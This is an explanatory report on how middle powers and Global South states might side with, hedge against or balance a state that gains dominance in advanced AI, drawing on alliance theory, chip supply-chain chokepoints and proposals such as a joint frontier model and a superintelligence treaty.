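# How middle powers and the Global South would respond to one state's AI dominance

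## What AI dominance means and how other states can respond

AI dominance is a lead in advanced artificial intelligence so large that no other state or likely coalition of states could match the leader's economic or military power without its consent. No state holds such a lead in late 2026. The United States is ahead, China competes with it, and companies in those two countries build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Other governments have to plan for the possibility that one state gains such a lead. They could side with it, balance against it, hedge by keeping several partners and some capacity of their own, or accept limits on their own AI in return for a share of the benefits.

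### Three degrees of dominance

A country has a commercial lead when its companies make the best models, sell most of the cloud services and attract most of the investment. Foreign companies lose business to it, but foreigners can still buy its products. Control over access is a stronger form of dominance, in which the leader's government decides which foreigners get chips, cloud services or models, and on what terms. A decisive military advantage would let the leader defeat or disarm any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.

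The United States now has the commercial lead in AI and some control over access to chips and models. In 2025 Washington required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then later reversed the requirement (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). In June 2026 a US order led the developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until the government lifted the controls. But the United States does not control every input. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, minerals that chips and other electronics need, according to *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a survey of the AI supply chain.

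No state has a decisive military advantage from AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes one as a possible result of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a system might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile, and either would undo the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these approaches and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them, and other analysts who expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. AI already speeds up war. Späth reports that in February 2026 it helped US planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. But Iran has no nuclear-armed submarines, so the episode is weak evidence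 about a contest with a state that has them.

Advice that suits one degree of dominance can fail at another. Späth argues that most states can get the AI they need without building frontier models. That is plausible while the leader has only a commercial lead, but having such AI would do little to help a state whose deterrent had stopped working.

### Who holds what in 2026

The figures below come from different years and measure different things, but the American lead in money and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) is so wide that these differences matter little.

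| Resource | United States | China | Others | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | about $286 billion | $12.4 billion, leaving out much state-directed money | – | 2025 | Brookings |
| AI computing capacity | about three-quarters | 15% | EU about 5% | 2025 | Späth |
| Notable new models | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 | 2025 | Brookings |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | – | – | TSMC of Taiwan about 92% | 2021 estimate | Späth |

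Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. China is closer to the United States in notable models (35 to 59) than in investment ($12.4 billion to $286 billion). The model counts are close enough for the two countries to be competitive. The investment gap would be too large for China to compete if the Chinese figure were complete, but it is not.

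Whether any third country has a frontier developer depends on the definition of "frontier". Späth counts one, the French company Mistral. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use a threshold based on the computation used in training, and estimate that Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere were both below it on 30 July 2026.

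The American lead in AI depends on chips largely made abroad. Nvidia and AMD design the processors in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and almost all of those come from the Dutch firm ASML. Because ASML's machines contain American components, Washington has been able to press the Dutch government to refuse export licences for China. Each of these is a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace. Chatham House, a London think tank, concludes that even the United States and China cannot become fully self-sufficient.

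Private companies held 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, according to Späth. An American lead is therefore largely a lead held by companies under US legal authority, and the extent of that authority matters a good deal to other states.

### Middle powers and the Global South

A middle power is a state with substantial economic or diplomatic weight that does not lead in frontier AI, which currently excludes only the United States and China among such states. Scholars dispute the term. The analyst Anton Leicht reserves it for the most advanced economies outside those two. Schwab and colleagues consider that too narrow, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They include any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but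 still influences how others sell, use or regulate the models. The definition affects the conclusions, because a national AI programme looks like the natural response for a group of rich economies but not for one that includes Kenya.

The Global South is the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which often negotiate together at the UN. In *The Hedgers*, Laïdi and Tiberghien (2026) define it more broadly, as all countries outside the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies). They consider that group too mixed to analyse as a whole, so they study eight of its stronger members: India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, South Africa and Brazil. These eight are also middle powers. Much of sub-Saharan Africa is in a very different position. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) describes states there and elsewhere that lack the reliable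 electricity, connections and capital to host large data centres and are still negotiating whether they will take part in AI at all.

### Four responses

In political science, bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or more threatening state. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have moved towards it by signing Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI, chip and mineral supply chains. Ereli lists the rewards of close alignment as guaranteed chips, access to frontier models and the standing of a trusted partner. But future access then depends on staying aligned with the leader's foreign policy, even if that policy changes.

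Balancing means building up one's own power, or joining others, to check the stronger state. China is the clearest case. In late 2025 it began requiring its chipmakers to use at least 50% domestically made equipment when they add capacity. Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have also reverse-engineered the firm's most advanced lithography machine, although in June 2026 it was unclear whether the copy fully worked. Middle powers have done much less. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool computing, large training runs and government purchasing, but even that plan is closer to hedging, because it is non-confrontational and would partly operate within Pax Silica.

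Hedging means maintaining ties with rival powers and some domestic capacity, so that no single outcome is ruinous. Japan's Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing Japanese models for robots and factories. The project is an attempt at sovereign AI, the ability to develop, run or control essential AI without another state's permission. But Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to US law.

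In exchange for restraint, the leader could offer benefits. A state would agree not to build certain kinds of AI, and the leader would transfer access, compute, income or know-how to it, which is called benefit sharing. The nearest example is a proposal for benefit sharing alone, the "AI Gavi" that Patricia Gruver-Barr and Gordon LaForge put forward for the think tank New America. Named after the alliance that brings vaccines to poor countries, it would assemble the finance, infrastructure and data that those countries cannot build up alone. As Ereli describes the plan, recipients would not have to give anything up.

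### How to tell them apart

Japan appears under two of the responses above. Alliance theory helps to classify such cases, although theorists disagree about what states are reacting to.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states react to power. With no government above them, they put security first and treat power as a means to it. A state that joins the stronger of two coalitions strengthens a partner that may later dominate it, so states tend to join the weaker one. Applied crudely to AI, this theory predicts that middle powers will drift towards China while the United States is ahead, but Japan and South Korea have moved closer to the United States.

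Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, which they judge by another state's total power, proximity, offensive capability and apparent aggressiveness. He studied alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia after 1945 and found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. In his account, states balance most readily when they are strong enough to affect the result, credible allies are available and the outcome is still open. Complete AI dominance would remove all three conditions, since by definition no likely coalition could match the leader. Walt's reasoning therefore suggests that states would balance before dominance arrives and do little balancing afterwards.

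Walt also tested whether foreign aid wins allies and found that, by itself, it had little effect on which side states chose. The same may be true of chips that a leading AI state supplies to win loyalty.

In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) objected to how Walt had picked his cases. Walt looked only at states facing a serious external threat, so he missed those that join the winner for gain. Italy declared war on France in 1940 to share in the spoils, and Stalin was eager to fight Japan in 1945 for much the same reason. Schweller argued that states balance to avoid losses but usually bandwagon for gain, which requires no threat. The Gulf states' AI deals of May 2025 look more like this kind of bandwagoning than surrender. Ereli describes chip access bundled with investment commitments, security guarantees and political alignment. The comparison is imperfect because Italy and the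 Soviet Union wanted territory, which the winner cannot easily take back, whereas a chip supply lasts only as long as the supplier allows.

Schweller also recounts Steven David's argument, relevant to poorer countries, that leaders of fragile states may side with a hostile outside power because their worst enemies are at home. Such a government could welcome the dominant state's AI for domestic reasons unrelated to the balance of power between states.

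Hedging fits none of these accounts well. Kuik's *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* defines it as a search for insurance when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. A hedging state actively signals that it is not taking sides, spreads its economic and strategic ties to avoid depending on any one partner, and pursues measures that offset one another, deferring to a great power on some matters and defying it on others. Governments almost never call this hedging, because doing so would reveal to a partner that they distrust it. On Kuik's reading, Malaysia and Vietnam hedge between Washington and Beijing, while Australia balances against China.

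By this test, Japan is a doubtful case of hedging. Noetra gives it some capacity of its own, but Japan is hardly signalling neutrality. It is better described as having sided with the United States while insuring itself against its own ally.

Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, calls hedging the usual behaviour of states that are not great powers. Whether a state hedges depends mostly on how certain it is of its main threat and of its main ally's support, according to *New Publication*, a notice of the book from Kuik's university, UKM. The evidence comes from states between competing powers, so it may not apply to a world with one dominant state, where there would be no other power to build ties with. Recent behaviour gives some support to that worry. Laïdi and Tiberghien observe that, under US pressure, Vietnam and Indonesia accommodated American demands because they depend on trade with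 the United States, and the Gulf states agreed to large financial demands. India, Brazil and South Africa resisted by leaning towards Russia and China.

### How threatening is an AI leader?

Walt's four factors do not give a single answer for the United States. Its total power is high, and AI is increasing it. Its offensive capability is also growing, as the Iran campaign showed.

Proximity has the opposite effect for most countries. The United States is an ocean away from Europe and East Asia, while China neighbors several of the states that have to choose sides. This largely explains why Japan sides with the United States. Judged by power, Japan is bandwagoning, because it has joined the stronger side, but judged by threat it is balancing, because China is the nearer danger. However, distance protects countries less from AI than from armies, since a company can suspend a model for users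 in Nairobi as easily as in Toronto.

Governments differ most in how they judge American intentions. Old allies can weigh decades of American protection against recent tariffs and threats. Most large states in the Global South have no US security guarantee to lose, and Laïdi and Tiberghien argue that abrupt American demands are convincing them that hedging is the only way to keep their autonomy. Power is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to differ on who is ahead and by how much. Officials in Tokyo and Brasília could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same reports.

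### Control of the hubs

Alliance theory deals mainly with armies and territory, but much of an AI leader's power over friendly countries would work through trade. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the standard account of that power, starts from how networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect where most others already are, because the service is most useful there. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic, and leaving them is hard unless many users move at once. Businesses build these hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over them can also use them to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut users off (the "chokepoint effect").

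To exploit a hub on its territory, a state also needs domestic institutions that can compel the hub's owner to act. In finance, the United States and its allies could both monitor and exclude banks through SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers, as long as the allies agreed. The United States could monitor the internet without anyone's consent, but it had no domestic institutions through which to demand that a country be cut off.

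Ereli calls compute almost a textbook case of both effects, cutting other states off and watching them. The first part seems right. US export law provides the institution that was missing for the internet, and some of its rules cover equipment that foreign firms make with American technology. The claim about watching is weaker. An American cloud or model provider may be able to see what its customers do, but it can't see what a state does with an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) run on the state's own machines, though that state still needs the chips.

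The chip hubs are also spread across several countries. Washington needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation, or enough pressure to obtain it, much as it needed its allies' cooperation over SWIFT. American firms depend on lithography, optics, wafers and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea, and Brookings treats this mutual need as a reason for restraint on all sides. Farrell and Newman expect the imbalance in such dependence to last, at least in the short to medium term, whereas older liberal theories of interdependence predicted that it would even out over time.

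### Where the positions divide

Siding with the leader and accepting restraint both depend on other states believing that the leader will keep its word after it has less need to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which others don't believe a promise because the party making it will later be able, and have reason, to break it. Greater dominance makes the problem worse because nobody could then enforce the deal.

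Hedgers worry more about catching up. Späth reports that open models have recently matched closed frontier models within three to six months, but presents this as an observation about the recent past, not a structural law. If the gap widens, or if being a few months behind matters more, a national programme built on open models will be much less useful.

People who agree on who holds the chokepoints still disagree about how much leverage they provide. A Dutch or Korean monopoly might win its owner a say in the leading state's decisions, but it could also provoke retaliation, so Brookings advises against using such positions to apply pressure.

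Exclusivity matters most to states that want to deal with both sides. Kazakhstan has signed Pax Silica and also joined WAICO, the Shanghai-based AI organisation that China initiated. A leading state with a strong enough position could make such states choose between them.

Finally, balancing faces a collective action problem. Several governments have to fund it, and each would like the others to pay. European states are still competing over where the computers will be located, whose company will lead and which country will get the jobs.

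## The case for siding with the leading state

The case for siding with the leader begins with the cost of catching up. The European Union would need about fifteen times its present AI computing capacity to match the United States, even if American companies stopped building more. Almost every other country is further behind. A government that cannot match the leader can buy the leader's systems or go without, and advocates of alignment see siding with the leader as the way to buy on good terms. They add that a country can gain a great deal from AI it did not build. For example, a factory that uses a foreign model to waste less steel keeps much of the saving.

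### Adopting frontier AI instead of building it

Leicht and Ball (2026) build a strategy on that last point in *The Race Worth Winning*, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in February. Anton Leicht studies the political economy of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and Dean Ball has worked on AI policy at the White House. They argue that middle powers were never going to win the race to build frontier models, but can still compete, and might even lead, in putting imported frontier AI to use in their governments and economies.

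The advice is for countries with functioning bureaucracies and industries, which the least developed countries mostly lack. Leicht and Ball expect adoption to take a generation. They think countries will fail at it in familiar ways, by taking half measures, closing their borders to the technology, or waiting for a home-grown solution that never arrives.

They also leave some large questions open. The strategy depends on long-term access, but nobody yet knows what contracts, technical arrangements and institutions could guarantee it. It is also unclear how governments will support their citizens if AI moves income from wages to capital, and from the countries that use AI to the countries that build it.

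Leicht now puts more weight on middle powers building frontier models. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview Reed (2026) recorded in June, Leicht argued that countries without frontier models of their own will by default take on the risks of AI and get few of the benefits. Leicht preferred that middle powers build these models together but thought they probably wouldn't. The fallback was to own whatever stays scarce once intelligence is abundant.

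How closely a country needs to align with the leading state depends on what that state thinks AI is for. Leicht's July 2025 essay, *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, compares a world where great powers treat AI as a weapon with one where they treat it like oil. If AI is a weapon, the leader shares its best systems only with a trusted circle. Other countries must then pick a patron, make it damaging for the leader to cut them off, and prove that they can stop smuggling and guard model weights (the files that contain a trained model). If AI is like oil, the leader wants to sell as much as possible, and a buyer needs revenue more than a patron. The Bennett School (2026), a policy institute at Cambridge, objects to arms-race language for a similar reason: it makes a country's interest in AI look like a matter of choosing a side.

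The hardest case for middle powers, according to Leicht, is one where Washington restricts its models while Beijing sells slightly weaker ones cheaply. A country that buys the Chinese models could later find that its security depended on the capabilities Washington had restricted.

### Davidson's bargain

In 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed that middle powers ask the United States for more than goodwill in return for their help, and do so while that help is still valuable. Davidson expects American companies to develop superintelligence under US jurisdiction and thinks the United States could end up producing, say, 99% of world output. But China might develop it first or win the industrial expansion that follows, so the United States needs help. The proposal is meant for liberal democracies with some influence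 over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of Europe.

These countries would keep supplying chips and chipmaking equipment and would back US foreign policy. In return they would insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. Davidson suggests several ways to make a refusal expensive:

- They could host secure data centres for AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access, which would also strengthen those companies in disputes with their own government.
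- They could use frontier AI so heavily that the companies would lose a large market by cutting them off.
- They could invest billions in the companies, once these are listed on the stock market, in return for access guarantees.

The United Arab Emirates has already traded money and land for chips in roughly this way. Davidson advises against building national frontier models, because catching up with the United States looks too hard.

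The plan also needs a credible alternative to the United States, and China is the only candidate. If Washington refused access and Beijing offered it, middle powers would sell their chips and equipment to China instead. Davidson admits this is far outside what politicians would now consider. It also conflicts with Leicht's advice, because an ally that visibly prepares to supply China is not proving itself trustworthy. Washington would probably answer a threat to redirect the whole trade with much more pressure than it put on the Dutch over ASML.

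The threat also works only while China is a serious competitor, because under AI dominance there would be no second supplier to turn to. Davidson expects allies' leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, and so adds measures to bind the United States beforehand, such as giving allies the ability to disable American data centres.

### Who keeps the gains

Davidson hopes that access to AI alone could keep middle powers economically relevant indefinitely. This requires AI companies to capture only a small part of the total gain that AI creates. It also requires most of the inputs that make AI useful to be outside the United States. These include factories, physical labour, expert know-how, supplier relationships and trusted brands.

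Other countries' share of the surplus depends on both premises multiplied together. Suppose AI companies keep 20% of the surplus and 70% of the remainder arises outside the United States. Other countries then receive 0.8 × 0.7, or 56% of the total. If the companies keep 60% and only 40% of the remainder arises abroad, other countries receive 16%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that other countries would lose most of the benefit if both premises turned out moderately worse than hoped.

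In support of the first premise, Davidson notes that the producers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small fraction of the surplus, and that several AI companies selling similar products would push prices down. That seems reasonable for an ordinary market, but the US government can restrict all the American companies together, and competition among them doesn't help a customer they are all forbidden to serve.

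The premise is also hard to reconcile with the reason for seeking a patron. If the best AI is only slightly more useful than open or cheap alternatives, AI companies can't charge much for it, but a country hardly needs the leader's favour either. If it is much more useful, the country needs the leader, and the leader's companies can charge a lot. Davidson's hope is most plausible in the narrower case where the best AI has a large advantage, several American companies compete and Washington lets them all sell.

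The second premise is true today. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, and most of the world's factories and skilled workers are elsewhere. But know-how and labour are the inputs that advanced AI is most likely to replace, and cheap robots would make it easier to build factories in America. In the interview with Reed, Leicht's fallback faces this problem, because the United States would have an incentive to re-industrialise and cut out its partners. Davidson's figure of 99% is for a world in which the premise no longer holds. Davidson therefore urges middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries and solar panels while they can.

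Both premises look more likely to hold over the next few years than after superintelligence. They are also more likely to hold for Germany or Japan than for most poor countries. Leicht pointed out in a 2025 essay that workers in low-income countries have been moving into skilled digital work, which AI may disrupt most.

### How states treated earlier leaders

If siding with a dominant state were usually a mistake, states would probably have learned to avoid it. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined five centuries of great-power alliances and found that whether great powers sided with the leading state depended on what kind of power it was.

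Levy and Thompson analysed Europe and the global maritime system separately because armies and navies threaten other states in different ways. A large army can cross a frontier, seize land and depose a government. A sea power usually has a smaller army and mainly wants markets. It has also tended to be the leading economy, as the Netherlands was in the seventeenth century and Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth. The researchers then tested, partly with regression analysis, whether a greater concentration of power led to more and larger alliances against the leader.

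Great powers often formed coalitions against a would-be hegemon in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, these coalitions became rarer and smaller. Alliances with the leading sea power were more frequent and larger than alliances against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that great powers wanted protection from a threatening land power or an old rival, access to the leader's trading system, or a share of the spoils in a war they expected it to win.

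Janžekovič (2024), in *The Balance of Sea Power in the Early Modern Era (1648–1713)*, finds more balancing at sea than this suggests. Governments counted one another's warships and guns and acknowledged a balance of sea power in their alliance treaties. The main participants, England, the Dutch Republic and France, all had large fleets, which is compatible with Levy and Thompson's expectation that sea powers threaten each other more than they threaten land powers. The equivalent today would be China balancing against the United States in AI while countries without frontier developers do not. Janžekovič also recounts that a publicist for Napoleon called in 1800 for Europe to unite against English supremacy at sea. Most of Europe's great powers instead spent much of the next fifteen years in British-led coalitions against France.

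The size of the lead also matters. Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argued that the American lead after the Cold War was too large and too broad for others to challenge, and that it was less alarming because oceans separated the United States from the other major powers. It also argued that a coalition was a poor substitute for a single strong state, since allies are slow to coordinate and each guards its own forces. Wohlforth concluded that a world with one superpower would be durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was American withdrawal. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* disputes that such a world is peaceful. As for durability, China has since narrowed the American lead through its own growth, not by assembling a coalition.

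Wohlforth's argument explains why states might not balance against an AI leader, but it gives them less reason to side with one, because a state too weak to resist can also stay neutral. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, uses European cases from 1683 to 1913 to argue that a great power weighs the threat from a potential hegemon against the threat from its neighbours. Siding with the hegemon protects the state from its neighbours but makes hegemony more likely, so it is the best choice when the neighbours are dangerous and the hegemon is unlikely to try to dominate everyone. Japan, with China next door, fits that description much better than Brazil does.

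### Sea power or land power?

A state with only a commercial lead in AI resembles a sea power, because it wants customers abroad and gains little from occupying their countries. Controlling other states' access to AI would be harsher, but sea powers have done something similar with blockades. On this evidence, many states would side with the United States at either stage, and would have sensible reasons for doing so.

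A decisive military advantage would make the leader more like a land power. Sea powers seemed safe partly because they had too few soldiers to conquer other great powers. AI that could disable a nuclear deterrent, or run large numbers of autonomous weapons, would remove that limit. The leader might still not want to invade anyone, but its allies would be relying on its intentions alone. They might notice the change only after they had lost the means to respond.

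History is much less comforting for the Global South. Levy and Thompson studied great powers, and they claim that leading powers respect sovereignty only "in more developed areas". The Dutch ruled Indonesia and the British ruled India, and each was, at different times, the leading sea power that other European states found tolerable.

### The Vassal's Wager

Researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture call siding with a superpower in a race to superintelligence the "Vassal's Wager". In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, they explain that the weaker state hopes the superpower will respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage. The superpower must first win the race without a devastating war between great powers and without losing control of its own AI.

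Even if each condition is fairly likely, the chance that all of them will be met can be low. Each illustrative probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | Probability | Chance of success so far |
|---|---|---|
| The patron wins the race | 70% | 70% |
| No great-power war | 80% | 56% |
| The patron keeps control of its AI | 80% | 45% |
| The patron respects its client | 70% | 31% |

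Raising all four figures to 90% brings the result to only 66%. Meeting one condition may also make another harder to meet, because a patron in a hurry to win has less time to make its AI safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply that racing raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control. It adds a third danger, damage to liberal democracy, which bears on the last row of the table because a client that trusts its patron for being a democracy has to consider whether the patron will remain one.

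Defenders of alignment can reply that other strategies face most of the same risks. A great-power war or an AI beyond human control would also harm countries that had not taken sides. Using the table's figures, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 64% whatever a middle power chooses, but aligning with the winner changes how the winner treats it.

Suppose a victorious rival would respect the sovereignty of the other side's client 20% of the time, and either winner would respect a neutral country's sovereignty 40% of the time. The client would then keep its sovereignty in about 35% of cases, and the neutral country in about 26%. Becoming a client is a bad bet under these assumptions, but still better than staying neutral. Neutrality becomes the better choice if winners respect neutral countries' sovereignty more than 55% of the time, so the decision depends heavily on how much the winner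 would value loyalty it no longer needed.

The reply is weaker if the client's help makes the shared disasters more likely. Chips, data centres and investment from allies would speed up the patron's programme, and Davidson concedes that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner. In the example, the client's advantage disappears if its support cuts the chance of avoiding both disasters from 64% to below about 47%. Davidson also thinks that stronger middle powers could press both superpowers to slow down, which would raise that chance. The wager assumes AI powerful enough to give one state a decisive advantage. If progress stops short of that, siding with the leader is a more ordinary decision about trade and defence, and a government has more chance to reverse it.

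## The case for balancing against it

Siding with the leader pays off only if the leader still values its followers once it no longer needs them. Governments that doubt this can try to stop one state from getting too far ahead, or at least keep some power to refuse its demands. Their argument grew stronger in June 2026, when an order barring only non-Americans from using two Anthropic models led the company to suspend them. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined calls for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

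In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that US officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and barely considered their allies, so Europe was not the target. In Walt's theory, states balance against a power that looks aggressive, but here the danger was US indifference. An indifferent power is harder to bargain with, because an ally has little to offer in exchange for reversing a decision that had nothing to do with that ally.

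Middle powers could respond by building a frontier model together, withholding supplies the leading state needs, threatening to disrupt its AI projects, or forming coalitions and setting rules to constrain it.

### A joint frontier model

If several democracies owned a frontier developer, no foreign government could switch off their best AI. Leicht guesses this would cost about $500 billion over four years, and says the figures should be within the right order of magnitude.

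| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit opposition at home | $80 billion |
| Staff, largely hired from American labs | $65 billion |
| Teams and technology from existing middle-power AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented or requisitioned compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
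| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

A company organised like an American lab would do the research, and each government would deal with it through one senior official. The governments would own the company, much as European states backed Airbus, and a member that left early would lose the money it had put in.

The founders Leicht considers most likely are the EU, Canada and Australia. Their combined GDP is roughly $25 trillion, so $125 billion a year would be about 0.5% of it. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea would raise the total to about $35 trillion and lower the cost to about 0.35%. NATO members have promised to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035, so the sum is affordable if governments think of the model as a weapon. Leicht made that comparison in the June interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast,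 arguing that nobody expects a warplane to earn its money back.

In the same interview, Leicht said that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the project's cost, because chips would be scarcer and American labs further ahead. Six months have now passed, so on that estimate a project launched in December 2026 would cost about $600 billion, or 0.6% of the smaller coalition's GDP each year.

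European governments have offered far less. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hopes investors will add €20 billion. The total is about $35 billion, or 7% of Leicht's original figure, and would pay for computers but not create a frontier developer. Brookings thinks Europe could borrow much more, but every member state must consent to changes to the EU's budget and revenue.

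Even a fully funded project would have to buy 3 million chips from an American company under American export law. Washington could refuse the licences or retaliate in other areas. Leicht mentions tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine, and Brookings adds stricter conditions in cloud contracts and trade measures against foreign semiconductors to the list. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling states that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Brookings points out that this wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power project with no connection to China.

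The easiest way to break the coalition would be to make one member a better offer. Britain, for instance, might get American data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since each still hopes to do better by dealing with Washington alone. The proposed remedy is for members to hand over most of their money and infrastructure at the start, with no right to take it back.

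The project's best protection may be that Washington would not take it seriously. Leicht suspects that American officials would expect another failed European attempt to catch up and might not block the chip exports until it was too late. That could work for a year or so, but it is a weak basis for spending $500 billion. Leicht would switch to the project only if the United States blocked the gentler alternative, in which allies host data centres in return for access.

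### Withholding machines, chips and memory

The coalition could protect its chip purchases by threatening to restrict exports of lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips if Washington stopped Nvidia from selling to its members. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield". The United States would only have to let the sales continue, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for that.

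In a reply to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers first pool their chokepoints to bargain for access to American models, and build their own model only if that fails. Bargaining is much cheaper because the chokepoints already exist, and a coalition that survived it would be better prepared to build a model.

The strength of the threat depends on how quickly the leader could find substitutes. No one has tested this, but past projects allow rough estimates.

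Dutch lithography machines would be the hardest to replace. ASML and its partners took about two decades to get from early research on extreme ultraviolet light to mass production in 2019. An American effort would start further along, because ASML makes the light sources in San Diego, but it would still need mirrors as good as those from Zeiss in Germany. Five to ten years seems a reasonable guess for how long it would take. Washington could also stop ASML from finishing its machines for anyone by withholding the light sources.

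Replacing Taiwan's chips would probably take three to five years for the most urgent AI needs, and longer for everything else. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. But Taiwan is the least likely of these suppliers to join an embargo, because it relies on the United States for protection against China.

Korean memory is the weakest of these levers. The American company Micron already makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, so the United States would only have to expand production. Building new factories takes two or three years. But Micron does much of its manufacturing in Taiwan and Japan, so replacing Korean supply would take longer if Japan joined the embargo.

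Strong AI might shorten the engineering work, though probably not the construction. In the meantime, an embargo would leave the leader's existing data centres running. A leader that expected a decisive advantage within two years could accept a shortage that began to hurt in the third. The threat of an embargo is more useful in a long contest, where the leader has to keep buying new chips to stay ahead. Refusing to service lithography machines would do damage sooner, but most of those machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so it would first hurt potential members of the coalition.

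The Dutch experience is discouraging too. ASML gives the Netherlands the strongest chokepoint in Europe, but guywj concedes that this has brought more American pressure and almost no influence, because the United States can escalate in defence, finance and trade. A pooled threat would spread the punishment across more countries. But Washington could still settle with them one at a time, and guywj accepts that this could break up the bargaining coalition as easily as Leicht's.

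### Threatening to disrupt the leader's AI

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a more dangerous form of balancing in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the rival's projects, covertly at first, then by openly attacking its data centres if that failed. Neither side would make a bid, because each would expect this response. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the superpowers are already in this position.

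The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate, whereas here the threatening state has to strike first, based on its estimate of a foreign laboratory's progress. That estimate may be wrong, and the leading state may reasonably doubt that its rival would dare to strike.

Each part of the threat is harder for a middle power. It would need to know that the leader was close, be able to cause a serious delay, and withstand the retaliation. France and Britain have good intelligence services, and their nuclear weapons make the most extreme reprisals unlikely. But those weapons don't protect against tariffs or the loss of American intelligence, and Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the United States. Most other middle powers have even less protection. An American ally would also be threatening the country that defends it.

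Sabotage would usually delay the leader's programme without ending it. The leader could repair the damage and spread its computers across more sites, so the middle power would have to act again, against a better-prepared opponent and at a growing risk of war. A government might run that risk if it believed the leader's success would end its own independence or kill its people. But it would struggle to convince others of that belief while its companies were still buying the leader's AI.

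A middle power's threat of sabotage is barely credible on its own. It could matter more as a supplement to a superpower's threat, for example if the middle power shared intelligence that made the leader's progress harder to hide. That requires a second superpower. Under full AI dominance, the leader could probably block the sabotage or punish it with little harm to itself.

### Treaties and sanctions

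The Conjecture researchers who described the Vassal's Wager want middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Members of their proposed treaty would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit purchases of non-members' AI services. As a country's research grew more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to self-defence. Members would impose every penalty together so that the target could not single one of them out for retaliation.

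The treaty, which is so far a proposal by researchers, would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Canada and Australia have slightly more than 20% of GDP but only about 6% of the world's people. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea raises the population share to about 9%. In practice, the treaty would need India or many other developing countries, whose companies would then have to give up some of the best AI services.

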